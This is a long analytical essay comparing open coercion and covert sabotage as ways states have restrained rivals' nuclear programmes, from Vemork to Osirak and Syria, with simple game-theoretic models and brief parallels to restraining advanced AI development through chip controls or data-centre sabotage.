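# Open coercion and covert competition as ways to restrain rivals' dangerous technology

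## What enforcers can do, openly or in secret

Governments that fear a rival's technology have tried to stop it openly, by threats or attack, and secretly, by sabotage or by cornering the supply of what the rival needs. On 6 April 1979 saboteurs, widely believed to be working for Israel, blew up parts of a nuclear reactor in a French warehouse two days before the parts were due to leave for Iraq. The French police could not name the attackers' nationality, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *No Clue As to Identity of Saboteurs of French Nuclear Plant*. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed the reactor itself, outside Baghdad. Israel announced the raid the next day and sent its reasons to the UN Security Council in its *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981).

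Both operations aimed to impose a safety constraint, which is a limit on building or using a technology that somebody considers dangerous to others. The enforcer is the actor that tries to impose the limit, and the target is the actor whose technology would be limited. The problem dates from the Second World War, when the United States and Britain feared a German atomic bomb. It has returned with advanced AI, which some researchers and officials consider comparably dangerous.

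Appeals to safety deserve some suspicion, because an enforcer can sincerely fear a technology and still benefit from being the only one to have it. When Israel announced its strike on Osirak, it cited a mortal danger to its people, but it had already built its own weapons reactor at Dimona, as the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* notes. Horschig writes in *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* that a state may also want its rivals to stay non-nuclear so that it can keep using conventional military force against them.

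### Acknowledgement and method

Open coercion means acknowledged threats, penalties or force, meant to make the target stop or to destroy what it has built. Covert competition means unacknowledged action to slow, deprive or overtake the target, such as sabotage, secretly buying supplies, recruiting its experts or secretly racing to build the technology first. The two differ in whether the enforcer acknowledges its actions, not in how violent those actions are. People who write about the subject often confuse these distinctions, associating open action with bombing and covert action with quiet dealing.

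Horschig defines counterproliferation as state-sanctioned force against a nuclear weapons programme, and she requires the force to have a "covert nature". Yet she counts limited military strikes among the methods and cites the 1981 raid, which was not covert. A broader definition is more useful, one that covers force or sabotage to stop or delay the spread of a weapon, whether or not anyone admits to it. *Sand in the gears* (Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer, 2025) separates what a state did from whether it admits responsibility. It defines covert action as any interference for which the responsible state disclaims responsibility, whatever form the interference takes. Sabotage degrades a system from within by aggravating the breakdowns and quarrels that every organisation suffers anyway, and the saboteur may deny it or boast about it.

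With the questions separated there are four combinations, and history has an example of each.

| | By force | By purchase, recruitment, denial of supplies or a race |
|---|---|---|
| **Acknowledged** | Israel's air strike on the Iraqi reactor, 1981 | United States controls on the export of advanced AI chips to China, from 2022 |
| **Unacknowledged** | Israel's air strike on a suspected Syrian reactor, 2007 | The Combined Development Trust, through which the United States and Britain secretly bought up uranium ore from 1944 |

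The top row is open coercion and the bottom row covert competition. The Syrian raid shows that a state can carry out a conspicuous attack without acknowledging it. Eight F-15 fighters flew the raid, and the briefing before the mission stated that nobody should attribute it to Israel, to lower the risk of all-out war. Heller (2018), in *Israeli military confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site in 2007*, reports that the Israeli military first admitted to it more than ten years later. The export controls fit the word "coercion" less well, because a government can deny chips to a rival either to change its mind or simply to hold back its industry whatever it decides. Washington gave military reasons for the 2022 rules, so they are at best a mixed case of a safety constraint. An openly declared race is harder still to place, since it hides nothing and need not threaten anybody. It belongs in the same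 cell as the chip controls, though whoever is racing may never ask the rival to stop.

"Unacknowledged" also covers several degrees of secrecy. Rovner and colleagues use the intelligence services' distinction between clandestine operations, in which the adversary notices nothing wrong, and covert ones, in which it sees the damage but cannot establish who did it. The ore purchases were meant to be clandestine. The explosion in the French warehouse was covert, since seven charges had gone off and what remained was attribution, or establishing who carried out a hidden act. Some enforcers are less secretive still, and let others guess their role while declining to confirm it. Enforcers may also acknowledge an operation later, as happened in 2018, so an operation is best classed by what the enforcer said at the time, when the target had to decide how to respond.

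### Threats, damage and promises

The usual vocabulary for pressure between states comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966). Its first chapter, "The Diplomacy of Violence", separates coercion from brute force. Brute force takes or destroys something without needing the victim's cooperation, while coercion influences the victim's choices by threatening pain that the victim can avoid by complying. By that standard, the bombing of the Iraqi reactor was mostly brute force, because Israel demanded nothing of Iraq. "Open coercion" as defined above is broader than Schelling's term and covers both, because enforcers tend to use both at once. Israel's 1981 announcement of the bombing, for example, ended with a vow never to let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction against Israel's people, which was a threat to whoever might try next.

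That vow is deterrence, a threat meant to keep a target from starting something. Compellence, a term Schelling introduced in *The Art of Commitment*, is a threat meant to make a target stop or undo what it has begun. His example of quiet, nonviolent compellence is from June 1945, when French troops were occupying the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until the troops left, and they did.

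Schelling thought compellence was harder than deterrence because of timing and clarity. A deterrer can draw a line, so the other side knows what to avoid, and then wait, indefinitely if all goes well. A compeller has to move first, keep up the pressure until the other side complies, set a deadline that is neither impossibly short nor long enough to ignore, and explain how much retreat is enough. This matters for safety constraints because an enforcer usually learns of a dangerous project after it has begun. The record of economic sanctions fits the argument. According to Horschig, sanctions have deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes but have not stopped programmes already under way. This evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because the states that keep building under sanctions are presumably the ones that wanted the weapon most.

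A threat can work by denial, which makes the project fail, or by punishment, which makes the target suffer for continuing it. Wrecking reactor parts before delivery is denial. The sanctions that the United States reimposed on Iran in 2018 were punishment (and Iran responded by enriching more uranium, as Horschig notes). Schaub (2009) puts the difference in terms of expected value: the target compares what it can expect from defiance with what it can expect from compliance, and denial lowers the benefits of defiance while punishment raises its costs. In symbols, the target gives way when

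p × B − C < V

where *p* is the chance that the project succeeds, *B* is what the finished weapon would be worth, *C* is the harm the target expects to suffer for carrying on, and *V* is what it expects if it complies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *B* is 10, *p* is 0.6, *C* is 1 and *V* is 3. Defiance is worth 5, and the project continues. Sabotage that halves the chance of success brings defiance down to 2, and so does a punishment that raises *C* to 4. Either should be enough.

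It is no longer enough if *V* falls too. A target that expects to be attacked even after it complies might put *V* at zero, and then defiance, at 2, is the better choice. Schelling therefore insists that every coercive threat needs a matching assurance that gives the target grounds to believe it will be left alone if it gives way. "One more step and I shoot" only works if stopping means that nobody shoots. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy gave such an assurance by pledging not to invade Cuba once the Soviet missiles had gone. Assurances are harder to give in compellence, because a target that gives way to one demand cannot know that the enforcer will not make another.

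A preventive attack bypasses bargaining. It aims to stop a future shift in power when no assault from the target is imminent, whereas a pre-emptive attack responds to an assault that the attacker believes is about to come. Israel's 1981 raid on the Iraqi reactor was preventive. Iraq had no bomb, and Israel argued in its announcement that it had to act before the reactor started up in July or September, because bombing it later would spread lethal fallout over Baghdad.

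### What there is to stop

An enforcer's choice of method depends heavily on the physical technology it wants to restrain. A nuclear bomb needs kilograms of material that can sustain a very fast chain reaction, and there are two main ways to get it.

Enriched uranium is one example. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs need, and almost all the rest is the heavier uranium-238. A gas centrifuge spins a gaseous uranium compound so fast that the heavier molecules drift towards the wall, leaving the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. Because each machine adds so little, an enrichment plant feeds the gas through long chains of them. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while bomb designers want about 90 per cent. The early stages of enrichment take the most work, so a state with a large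 stock at 20 per cent has already done most of the work needed to reach 90 per cent.

The other route is plutonium, which forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. The operator removes the used fuel and extracts the plutonium chemically, which is called reprocessing. The building that Israel destroyed in Syria was allegedly a reactor well suited to this, able to produce enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year, according to *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)*, a profile by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. Syria has always denied it. The two routes pose different problems for an enforcer. A reactor is a single large structure that takes years to build and is hard to disguise. Centrifuges fit into ordinary-looking halls or under a mountain, and a state that has learned to make them can make more.

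Both routes use equipment that also has peaceful uses, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty tries to manage that overlap. It opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The treaty lets five states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons but obliges them to make good-faith efforts at disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire any. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, checks that promise through inspections and monitoring known as safeguards. According to the Arms Control Association, safeguards at the Iraqi reactor were to include regular visits, automatic cameras around the core and lead seals on the fuel rods. Ordinary safeguards concentrate on what a state has declared, and an optional additional protocol gives inspectors more ways to look for undeclared activity. The treaty did not prevent India, Pakistan, Israel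 or North Korea from getting the bomb, but it gives an enforcer a public rule to cite and lets a target show that it is complying.

The scarce ingredient in AI is computing power. A developer creates a large model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips work for weeks or months to adjust billions of numerical settings, called weights, until the model performs well. The chips sit in data centres, warehouse-sized buildings that can draw as much electricity as a city. A handful of firms design the most advanced chips, and very few factories, most of them in Taiwan, can make them. An enforcer could therefore withhold the chips, damage the data centre or its power supply, or tamper with the training run through its software and data. Some enforcers hope to prevent superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

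The parallel with uranium has limits. A trained model is a file that an owner or a thief can copy, unlike plutonium, although running it still requires chips. A data centre that trains a dangerous model looks much like one that serves customers, and there is no treaty-based inspectorate like the IAEA to tell them apart.

### How to judge success

Four tests make such different operations comparable, and the Iraqi ones show what each involves.

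The most obvious measure of sabotage is the delay it gains, but that delay is hard to estimate. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported in 1979 that the wrecked equipment for the Osirak reactor would take two years to rebuild. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak* puts the setback to the project at six months, USC Dornsife calls the sabotage a partial success, and the Arms Control Association counts it as a failure. Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Replacing a part can take much longer than the delay to the whole programme, if work continues elsewhere or the supplier finds a quicker fix. The delay to the programme is the one that matters, and estimating it requires a guess about how fast the target would have moved if left alone.

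An attack may delay the target's programme by two years but also persuade the target to try three times as hard afterwards. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) found that the 1981 raid forced Iraq onto a slower technical route but also set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed. A useful assessment of the raid has to include both effects.

The third test is how much the action harms the enforcer, whether through lost money, lives or allies, exposed agents, or a war. After Israel's 1981 strike, even the United States, its closest partner, condemned it and suspended a delivery of military aircraft, according to the introduction to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Foreign Ministry Statement on Suspension of Delivery of U.S. Aircraft* (1981). The harm also includes retaliation and any movement up the escalation ladder, the ranked list of hostile steps from the mildest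 to the most severe.

Effects on third parties are the easiest to overlook because neither side has much reason to count them. Other states watch what happens to a target and may decide to give up their own projects, or to hide them better and finish sooner. Institutions can also suffer. Iraq's reactor was under international safeguards when Israel bombed it. In their note on the IAEA's *Attack on the Iraqi Nuclear Research Centre, 7 June 1981* (1981), the Wilson Center's archivists list the agency's credibility as the raid's second casualty, after the reactor.

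## Why secrecy helps sabotage and weakens threats

Sabotage works best when the target does not know that anybody is interfering, but for a threat to work, the target must know who is making it, what prompted it, and how to avoid the harm. Much of the choice between covert competition and open coercion depends on this difference.

### A threat needs a promise

Schelling's point about assurance becomes more exact if the chance of being attacked after complying gets a number of its own. Suppose a state is building a weapon worth *G* to it. If it continues, the enforcer attacks with probability *t*, and an attack destroys the weapon and does further damage *L*. If it stops, it gets something worth *C*, such as an end to sanctions, but the enforcer might attack anyway, with probability *a*. Continuing is worth (1 − *t*)*G* − *tL* and stopping is worth *C* − *aL*, so the threat works only if

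(t − a)L > (1 − t)G − C

The left side is the extra punishment that defiance brings, and the right side is what the target gives up by stopping. Take some invented values: *G* = 100, *L* = 20, *C* = 0 and *t* = 0.9. If the target is sure that the enforcer will leave it alone after it stops, *a* is 0, the left side is 18 and the right side is 10, so it stops. If it thinks there is an even chance of an attack after it complies, *a* is 0.5 and the left side falls to 8, so it keeps building, although the enforcer is as strong and determined as before. With these numbers, the threat fails once *a* reaches 0.4.

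An enforcer whose threat is failing can sometimes make it work by threatening more damage. With *a* at 0.5, raising *L* from 20 to 30 brings the left side up to 12, which is enough. But if the target thinks an attack is equally likely whatever it does, *t* − *a* is zero and no amount of extra damage will change its mind. The enforcer would then have to offer a reward worth more than 10. Rewards also help in less extreme cases. With *a* at 0.5, a reward *C* of 5 lowers the right side to 5, and the original threat succeeds.

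This is a crude picture of a government, but it shows why motives matter. The value of *a* is the target's belief, so an enforcer that would benefit from a weaker rival for reasons unrelated to safety will struggle to lower it.

Secrecy makes coercion harder. Vićić, Davis and Mehta (2025), in *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions*, summarise the conditions that Schelling's successors usually set for coercion: the target must know that it is being harmed because of something it is doing, and that the harm will end if it stops. Anonymous sabotage meets neither condition. An enforcer that denies blowing up a warehouse can hardly promise not to blow up another. And once a target suspects sabotage, any breakdown after it complies may look like a broken promise, even if a faulty bearing caused it.

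Unattributed attacks may still coerce a target in some cases. Vićić and colleagues describe a model by Joseph (2025) in which any of several states might be behind the attacks. The target never learns who is responsible, but it notices that attacks keep following the same behaviour and eventually stops that behaviour, as in Pavlovian conditioning. This works only if the pattern is consistent and the target knows that somebody is attacking it.

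### What secrecy is good for

Governments often hide operations that their enemies already know about. Austin Carson's *Secret Wars* (2018) argues that secrecy makes it easier for the victim not to retaliate, because an acknowledged attack puts its leaders under pressure from their public and allies to hit back. The victim may also keep quiet, since exposing the attack would create that pressure. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American aircraft. American leaders knew but did not tell the public because they, like Stalin, wanted to avoid a wider war between their countries.

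Syria's response to Israel's unacknowledged 2007 raid is weaker evidence for Carson than it appears, because a government caught building a secret reactor has its own reasons for silence. Syria did not retaliate, and it bulldozed what remained of the building. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, interprets the bulldozing as an apparent attempt to keep inspectors and others from learning more about the site. Carson's argument also requires both sides to prefer restraint. A target that wants a confrontation or sympathy abroad can publish what it knows.

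Hidden sabotage can also make a target lose faith in its own people. When equipment fails for no visible reason, managers tend to blame the parts or the engineers. Vićić and colleagues argue that leaders may then stop trusting their experts' advice, or start looking for traitors among them. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, inspired their argument, but they note that Soviet saboteurs also damaged bridges and other infrastructure in ways that made the damage look accidental.

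In their model, sabotage achieves only this loss of confidence. A project has a true chance of success *b*, which the target cannot observe. The target sees a reading *θ*, which one can think of as a judgement based on how well the machines are running. If nobody interferes, *θ* equals *b*. A hidden attack does no physical damage but reduces the reading to *b*/(1 + *γ*), where *γ* is the strength of the distortion. The enforcer also openly threatens sanctions that would cost the target *S*, while success would bring the target a prize worth *V*. A target that treated its reading as the true chance of success would give up whenever *θ* was below *S*/*V*.

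The target does not know whether this enforcer is capable of such an attack, so it adjusts its reading, *θ*. If *p* is the probability that there is no attack, it estimates its chance of success as *pθ* + (1 − *p*)(1 + *γ*)*θ*. Suppose *S*/*V* is 0.3, *γ* is 1 (so an attack halves the reading), and the target thinks an attack is as likely as not. It then multiplies its reading by 1.5 and gives up when the reading is below 0.2. If there is an attack, a reading of 0.2 corresponds to a true chance of 0.4. The sabotage therefore causes the target to abandon every project with a true chance between 0.3 and 0.4, which it would otherwise have continued.

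The trick fails if the target suspects it. A target that thinks an attack is 90 per cent likely multiplies its reading by 1.9, so an attacked project survives unless its true chance is below about 0.32. The enforcer has gained almost nothing, but stopping would leave it worse off, because a target that kept inflating an undistorted reading would give up only if the true chance were below 0.16. Vićić and colleagues point out that such an enforcer would be better off without the capability if it could prove that it had given it up. An enforcer that never had the capability is also worse off if others wrongly believe it has it.

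The benefit is probably smaller than the formula implies. The formula keeps the target's suspicion at its starting level after a poor reading, but a poor reading is evidence of sabotage. If all true chances from 0 to 1 are equally likely at the start, a target that takes this into account multiplies its reading by about 1.67 in the first example, and the cutoff for an attacked project drops from 0.4 to 0.36. The effect remains but is less than two-thirds as large.

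The result depends on the sanctions, because the target has no reason to abandon even a failing project unless it faces a penalty that it knows about and can escape by giving up. In this model, sabotage lowers the expected benefit of continuing, while the open threat supplies the demand and the penalty. This is an argument for using both, provided that the target does not link the sabotage to the threat.

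### Threats that cannot be shown

A secret capability is difficult for an enforcer to use as a threat. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, compare cyberattacks with nuclear weapons and conclude that secret capabilities are better for "winning" than for "warning". A nuclear power loses little by displaying its missiles, because an enemy that knows all about them still cannot reliably stop them. A cyberattack, however, relies on a weakness that the target has not noticed. Details specific enough to convince the target will usually let it repair the weakness, and a threat without details sounds like a bluff. Unknown software flaws sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars on the grey market but are worth almost nothing once public.

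A weapon cannot deter rivals who do not know about it. During the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers used practice depth charges and hand grenades to signal a Soviet submarine, B-59, to surface. Their crews did not know that it was carrying a nuclear torpedo, and would presumably have been more careful if they had. Because the torpedo was secret, it did nothing to protect the submarine, and it came close to starting a nuclear war.

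Gartzke and Lindsay give Pearl Harbor as an older example. Japan might have gained something by showing Washington how much damage it could do, but the Americans would have responded by dispersing their fleet, and Japan could then have threatened much less damage. An enforcer planning to sabotage a laboratory or a power supply has the same problem whenever the target could defeat the plan with guards, spare parts or a software update. The problem also applies to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed standoff in which states refrain from a bid for AI dominance because their rivals would sabotage it.

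The problem is less severe for capabilities that survive exposure. President Nixon could use the secret bombing of Cambodia to signal privately to his opponents because they could not stop the bombers just by knowing about them. Gartzke and Lindsay also say that an attacker might reveal implants in hardware that the victim cannot reach quickly, and extract concessions before the victim removes them. A general reputation for skill may also discourage some challenges without revealing any particular method. But in the model by Vićić and colleagues, a reputation for hidden sabotage makes targets discount their bad readings. An enforcer therefore cannot get the full benefit of both the reputation and the sabotage.

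Successful sabotage can be dangerous if it stays secret. If an attacker has secretly disabled part of a rival's nuclear command system, the rival will keep making threats it can no longer carry out, and the attacker will keep defying them. Both sides then enter a crisis expecting to win, which is one of the standard explanations for how wars start. Gartzke and Lindsay are writing about states that already have nuclear weapons. A state still years from its first bomb has less to misjudge, though its leaders might still pick a fight because they assume the bomb will be ready soon.

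### Attacking before the balance shifts

War is costly for both sides, so we still need to explain why an enforcer would attack a project when it could buy the target off. James Fearon gave three possible answers in 1995, recounted in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017). The two sides may be fighting over something they cannot divide, they may know different things about each other, or they may be unable to commit to a deal. Robert Powell developed the third answer, the commitment problem, in papers of 2004 and 2006, and it best fits a weapon still under construction.

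In another example with invented numbers, two states are dividing something worth 100 a year for two years. A war costs each of them 20, and the winner takes everything from then on. The enforcer would win a war this year with probability 0.9, but next year its rival will have the bomb and the probability will fall to 0.3. Attacking now is worth 0.9 × 200 − 20, or 160. If the enforcer waits, the rival can offer it at most the whole 100 this year. Next year the rival will insist on at least the 50 it could expect from fighting (0.7 × 100 − 20), which leaves the enforcer at most 50. Waiting is therefore worth at most 150, so the enforcer attacks.

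Both sides lose by this. The rival's expected gain from a war this year is zero (0.1 × 200 − 20), so it would gladly accept 30 over the two years and leave the enforcer 170. But it could get 50 next year by breaking the agreement, and both sides know it. This time the rival is the one that can't give a credible assurance, because nothing would hold it to a promise to stay moderate once it is strong. Inspections and the dismantling of equipment are therefore worth much more to an enforcer than a pledge.

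The example assumes that the enforcer can tell when a rival is building the weapon. Debs and Monteiro (2014), whose work Jelnov and colleagues summarise, studied what happens when it cannot. If a strong state has very good intelligence, a weaker one will not start building, because the strong state would find out and attack. If the strong state's intelligence is poorer, the weaker state may be tempted to build in secret, and the strong state may attack one that is not building anything. Debs and Monteiro apply this to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Iraq could not commit to never seeking nuclear weapons, and the United States could not be sure that Iraq was not already seeking them.

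In Jelnov and colleagues' model, the enforcer also does not know how much the target would mind opening its facilities to inspectors. The target decides whether to build a bomb, and if it has not built one, it can prove this by letting inspectors in. The enforcer wants to destroy any bomb but would rather not attack an empty site. Its intelligence service reports correctly with probability *α*, between a half and one. Some targets would accept inspection to avoid an attack, but others would rather be bombed than inspected. Jelnov and colleagues give Saddam Hussein as an example of the second type, because proving that he had no such weapons would have weakened him at home and, he thought, encouraged Iran and Israel to attack.

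Their main finding is that an enforcer with less accurate intelligence is more aggressive, not more cautious as one might expect. Part of the explanation is that an unreliable report of no bomb does little to reassure the enforcer. Suppose the enforcer initially sees a 30 per cent chance of a bomb, and its spies report none. If they are right 90 per cent of the time, the chance falls to under 5 per cent. If they are right only 60 per cent of the time, it is still 22 per cent. The target's behaviour explains the rest. Over a considerable range, poor intelligence makes building a bomb more attractive, which gives the enforcer better grounds for suspicion. The effect is strong enough that a more reliable intelligence service makes the enforcer more hesitant even when the service reports a bomb.

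For some parameter values, the model also produces an outcome the paper calls tragic, in which the target builds nothing and the spies correctly report this, but the target refuses inspection and the enforcer attacks anyway.

The result depends on assuming that attacking an empty site hurts the enforcer. That is reasonable for an enforcer mainly worried about safety, but one that wants to weaken the target or seize its resources, a possibility that Debs and Monteiro include, might not mind the mistake. Jelnov and colleagues also assume that the target cannot affect what the spies report, whereas states with secret programmes work hard to do so. Still, their finding suggests a drawback to sabotage. An agent who could report on a programme from inside risks exposure by damaging it. An enforcer that loses its best source this way knows less about the programme and may be quicker to bomb it.

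### Comparing sabotage with a strike

A simple way to compare the methods is to take the delay that each one buys and subtract whatever the target makes up by working harder afterwards:

months gained = chance of success × delay − chance of discovery × acceleration

The values below are invented.

| | Sabotage | Air strike |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Delay if it succeeds | 18 months | 36 months |
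| Chance of discovery | 0.5 | 1 |
| Acceleration if discovered | 12 months | 24 months |
| **Months gained** | **4.8** | **4.8** |

The strike is more likely to work than sabotage and does twice the damage, but it is impossible to hide and provokes a much bigger effort in response. On average the two produce the same delay, so the choice depends on the risk of escalation. If the enforcer would give up 60 months of delay to avoid a war, and the chance of war is 10 per cent after a strike and 2 per cent after sabotage, the strike has a net value of minus 1.2 months and sabotage has a net value of 3.6 months.

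The strike has a worse worst case than sabotage, which the averages don't show. The strike delays the weapon by 12 months if it succeeds, but it fails one time in five, and the weapon then arrives two years sooner than if the enforcer had done nothing. Sabotage at its worst brings the weapon forward by one year. An enforcer that mainly fears a sudden breakthrough should give the worst case more weight than the average.

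Small changes to the inputs change the results a great deal. If the chance of discovering the sabotage is 0.7 instead of 0.5, the gain from sabotage falls by half, to 2.4 months. If the strike provokes only 18 months of acceleration, the gain from the strike more than doubles, to 10.8 months, but nobody knows in advance how much acceleration a strike will provoke. The formula also leaves out how one attempt affects the next. A discovered saboteur will find it harder to try again, and a bomber may find that the target has moved its equipment underground.

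### The record of attacks on nuclear programmes

After Israel's 2007 raid on Syria, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps tried to list every attack on a nuclear facility since 1941. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012) explains that they also looked for cases in which a government seriously considered an attack but decided against it. They found many. Fuhrmann's chapter includes an Egyptian plan to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967 and a Soviet request in the 1970s for American help in attacking a South African plant. In the 1980s, the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute.

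Their first study, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, statistically analyzed cases up to 2000 to find out when states attack, or consider attacking, nuclear programs. They were much more likely to do so when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when the target was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policy interests clashed. The coefficient for violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. Another team reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same figure. The rerun confirms the calculation but doesn't test whether the list of cases was complete.

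An earlier version of the paper, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2009), reported that neither the prospect of retaliation nor international condemnation deterred attackers. States accepted serious consequences if they felt threatened enough. Yet Fuhrmann's own chapter describes several leaders who held back because of the consequences. Indian officials feared condemnation if they bombed Kahuta, and George W. Bush refused Israel's request to bomb the Syrian reactor because he expected "severe blowback". The two findings may be compatible. A leader who plans an attack and then abandons it because of the likely consequences still counts as having considered one, so an analysis that combines attacks with serious plans would tend to miss the deterrent effect.

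The second study examined the effectiveness of 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective because bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were. The successful strikes came well before the target was close to a bomb, when an attack is hardest to justify under international law and most likely to bring condemnation. An enforcer that waits for a better legal case will probably find the programme harder to set back.

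Fuhrmann and Kreps identified some reasons why the peacetime strikes succeeded. Iraq and Syria had each concentrated its work in one place that Israel could find. Both also depended on foreign help, and France refused to keep helping Iraq's nuclear programme after the raid. These conditions are useful for judging other targets, but the evidence for them is thin. Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime strikes by 2012, both by Israel, which presumably chose targets it expected to be able to destroy. They also thought an attack on Iran was less likely than press coverage implied, partly because Iran had no history of open war with Israel or the United States. They did not rule one out, and the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 (The Soufan Center, 2025).

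The biggest gap in Fuhrmann's survey for comparing open and secret methods is its coverage of sabotage. It includes the wartime sinking of a ferry carrying heavy water from Norway and an American idea of sending Taiwanese saboteurs into China, but no peacetime sabotage that anyone carried out. It omits the 1979 explosion in the French warehouse. Horschig also counts sabotage, cyberattacks and assassinations, which adds many more incidents but also more doubtful ones. For example, she includes the 2020 sabotage of an Iranian missile facility at Khojir, but notes that nobody has attributed it to Israel with full confidence.

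The missing cases can be either successes or failures, because the best sabotage goes unnoticed and so do attempts that achieve nothing. The known cases are unreliable too, since intelligence services leak their successes, governments blame foreign agents for their own accidents, and some real attacks are recorded as engineering failures. The hidden cases could therefore shift the comparison in either direction, and a larger dataset would not resolve this unless it included records from inside the target's programme.

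## The German, Soviet and Chinese bomb projects, 1942–1964

An American mission called Alsos followed the Allied armies across Europe, seized the papers of the German wartime bomb project and questioned its scientists. From this evidence, historians can tell that the project was very different from what the enforcers had feared.

### Heavy water from Vemork

Germany's physicists wanted to build a reactor, which could later have made plutonium. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them. The practical choices were very pure graphite and heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. By early 1941 the Germans had given up on graphite. *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020) blames a faulty experiment by the physicist Walther Bothe, but *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024) argues that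 Bothe was right about the graphite Germany could get. *An Early History of Heavy Water* (Waltham, 1998) says that the Germans suspected impurities and worked out how to remove them, but that the army refused to pay for trials. That left heavy water, which only Norsk Hydro's plant at Vemork, Norway, made in quantity.

The first attempt to keep heavy water from Germany was a purchase. In March 1940 a French intelligence officer, Lieutenant Allier, persuaded Norsk Hydro to hand over its whole stock of 185 kilograms and give France first claim on future output. As a precaution, he booked himself and the cargo onto two flights, and German aircraft forced down the one he did not take. Nobody died and Germany got none of the stock. But Germany invaded Norway a month later and soon controlled the plant. By Waltham's figures, the new managers raised output from 20 litres a year to a ton.

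According to The National Archives' *Audacious raids*, the British decided in July 1942 that destroying the stocks and the equipment was of the highest importance. American commanders wanted to bomb the plant. Leif Tronstad, a Norwegian chemist who had helped design it, objected that bombs would kill civilians and would probably miss the important parts, which were in the basement of a building that National Geographic's *Troops on Skis* (2016) calls a fortress of steel and stone. The British therefore sent soldiers in two gliders, and both crashed. The Germans executed the survivors and found a map that marked Vemork as the target. Helberg (1947), in *The Vemork Action*, describes the mass arrests, extra guards, mines and floodlights that followed, from the point of view of the Norwegian scouts hiding nearby.

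| Operation | Date | Heavy water lost | Recovery | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glider landing | 19 November 1942 | None | Not applicable | About 40 British |
| Commando raid | 27–28 February 1943 | About 500 kg | Running again by May 1943 | None |
| American bombing | 16 November 1943 | Little | Germans gave up production at Vemork | 22 Norwegian civilians |
| Sinking of the ferry *Hydro* | 20 February 1944 | About 500 kg, mostly very dilute | None | 14 Norwegians, 4 Germans |

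The dates and most of the other figures come from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Operation Gunnerside* (2017). The nine Norwegians who carried out the February raid wore British uniforms, hoping that the Germans would blame Britain and spare the local population. The raid was stealthy but not covert in the sense of the other cases, because the saboteurs wanted the Germans to know who was responsible. Britain was already at war with Germany, so it had nothing to gain by denying its role.

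Accounts of the bombing disagree. Hydro's own history, *1943*, reports that the bombers totally destroyed the power station and the electrolysis plant, while the museum and Waltham describe minimal damage to the heavy-water equipment. The disagreement matters less because the Germans stopped production at Vemork anyway. They expected more raids and, Waltham adds, feared for the explosives production on the same site, so much of the bombing's effect came from the threat of more bombing.

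The bombing did the most to cut off the supply. The commando raid destroyed the purest heavy water with the least loss of life, but the plant was working again within about three months, and British planners thought a second raid would be extremely difficult against the new defences. The bombing ended production and led the Germans to move the remaining stock by ferry, which made the last attack possible. Tronstad was nevertheless right that bombing would kill civilians, and largely right that it would not destroy the equipment in the basement.

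None of this came close to deciding whether Germany got the bomb. A reactor needed 4 to 5 tons of heavy water, so the raid destroyed about a tenth of one load. The campaign may have done more harm by disrupting an extension to the plant that German chemists hoped would produce a full load every year. The United States took 31 months to get from its first chain reaction to its first plutonium explosion. At that speed, even if everything had gone well and Germany had started a reactor in mid-1944, it would not have had a bomb until early 1947, more than a year after it surrendered in May 1945.

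Germany was working far more slowly. No more than 70 scientists ever took part, by Waltham's count, and only 40 of them spent more than half their time on the reactor. In June 1942 Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading theorist, told the armaments minister, Albert Speer, that Germany could not produce a bomb because it had no way of enriching uranium on a large scale. Speer recalled in his memoirs that the government had given up on building a bomb by the autumn. The British decided to attack Vemork a month after Heisenberg met Speer. When American troops reached the last German reactor, in a cave at Haigerloch, it had never sustained a chain reaction. Physics World's *A daring raid* treats the loss of a few months' heavy water as one of the project's many problems.

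The attacks were still reasonable, because the Allies knew only that Germany wanted a great deal of heavy water. The February raid was a precaution that took few resources, and it was a small part of the Allied response. Most of that response went into the Manhattan Project, the American side of a secret race to build the bomb. Robert Furman, who ran the project's foreign intelligence, remembered it as "built on fear" that Germany would get there first. Papers that the Alsos mission captured in Strasbourg in November 1944 convinced its scientists that Germany had no bomb, but the American project continued.

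### The world's uranium

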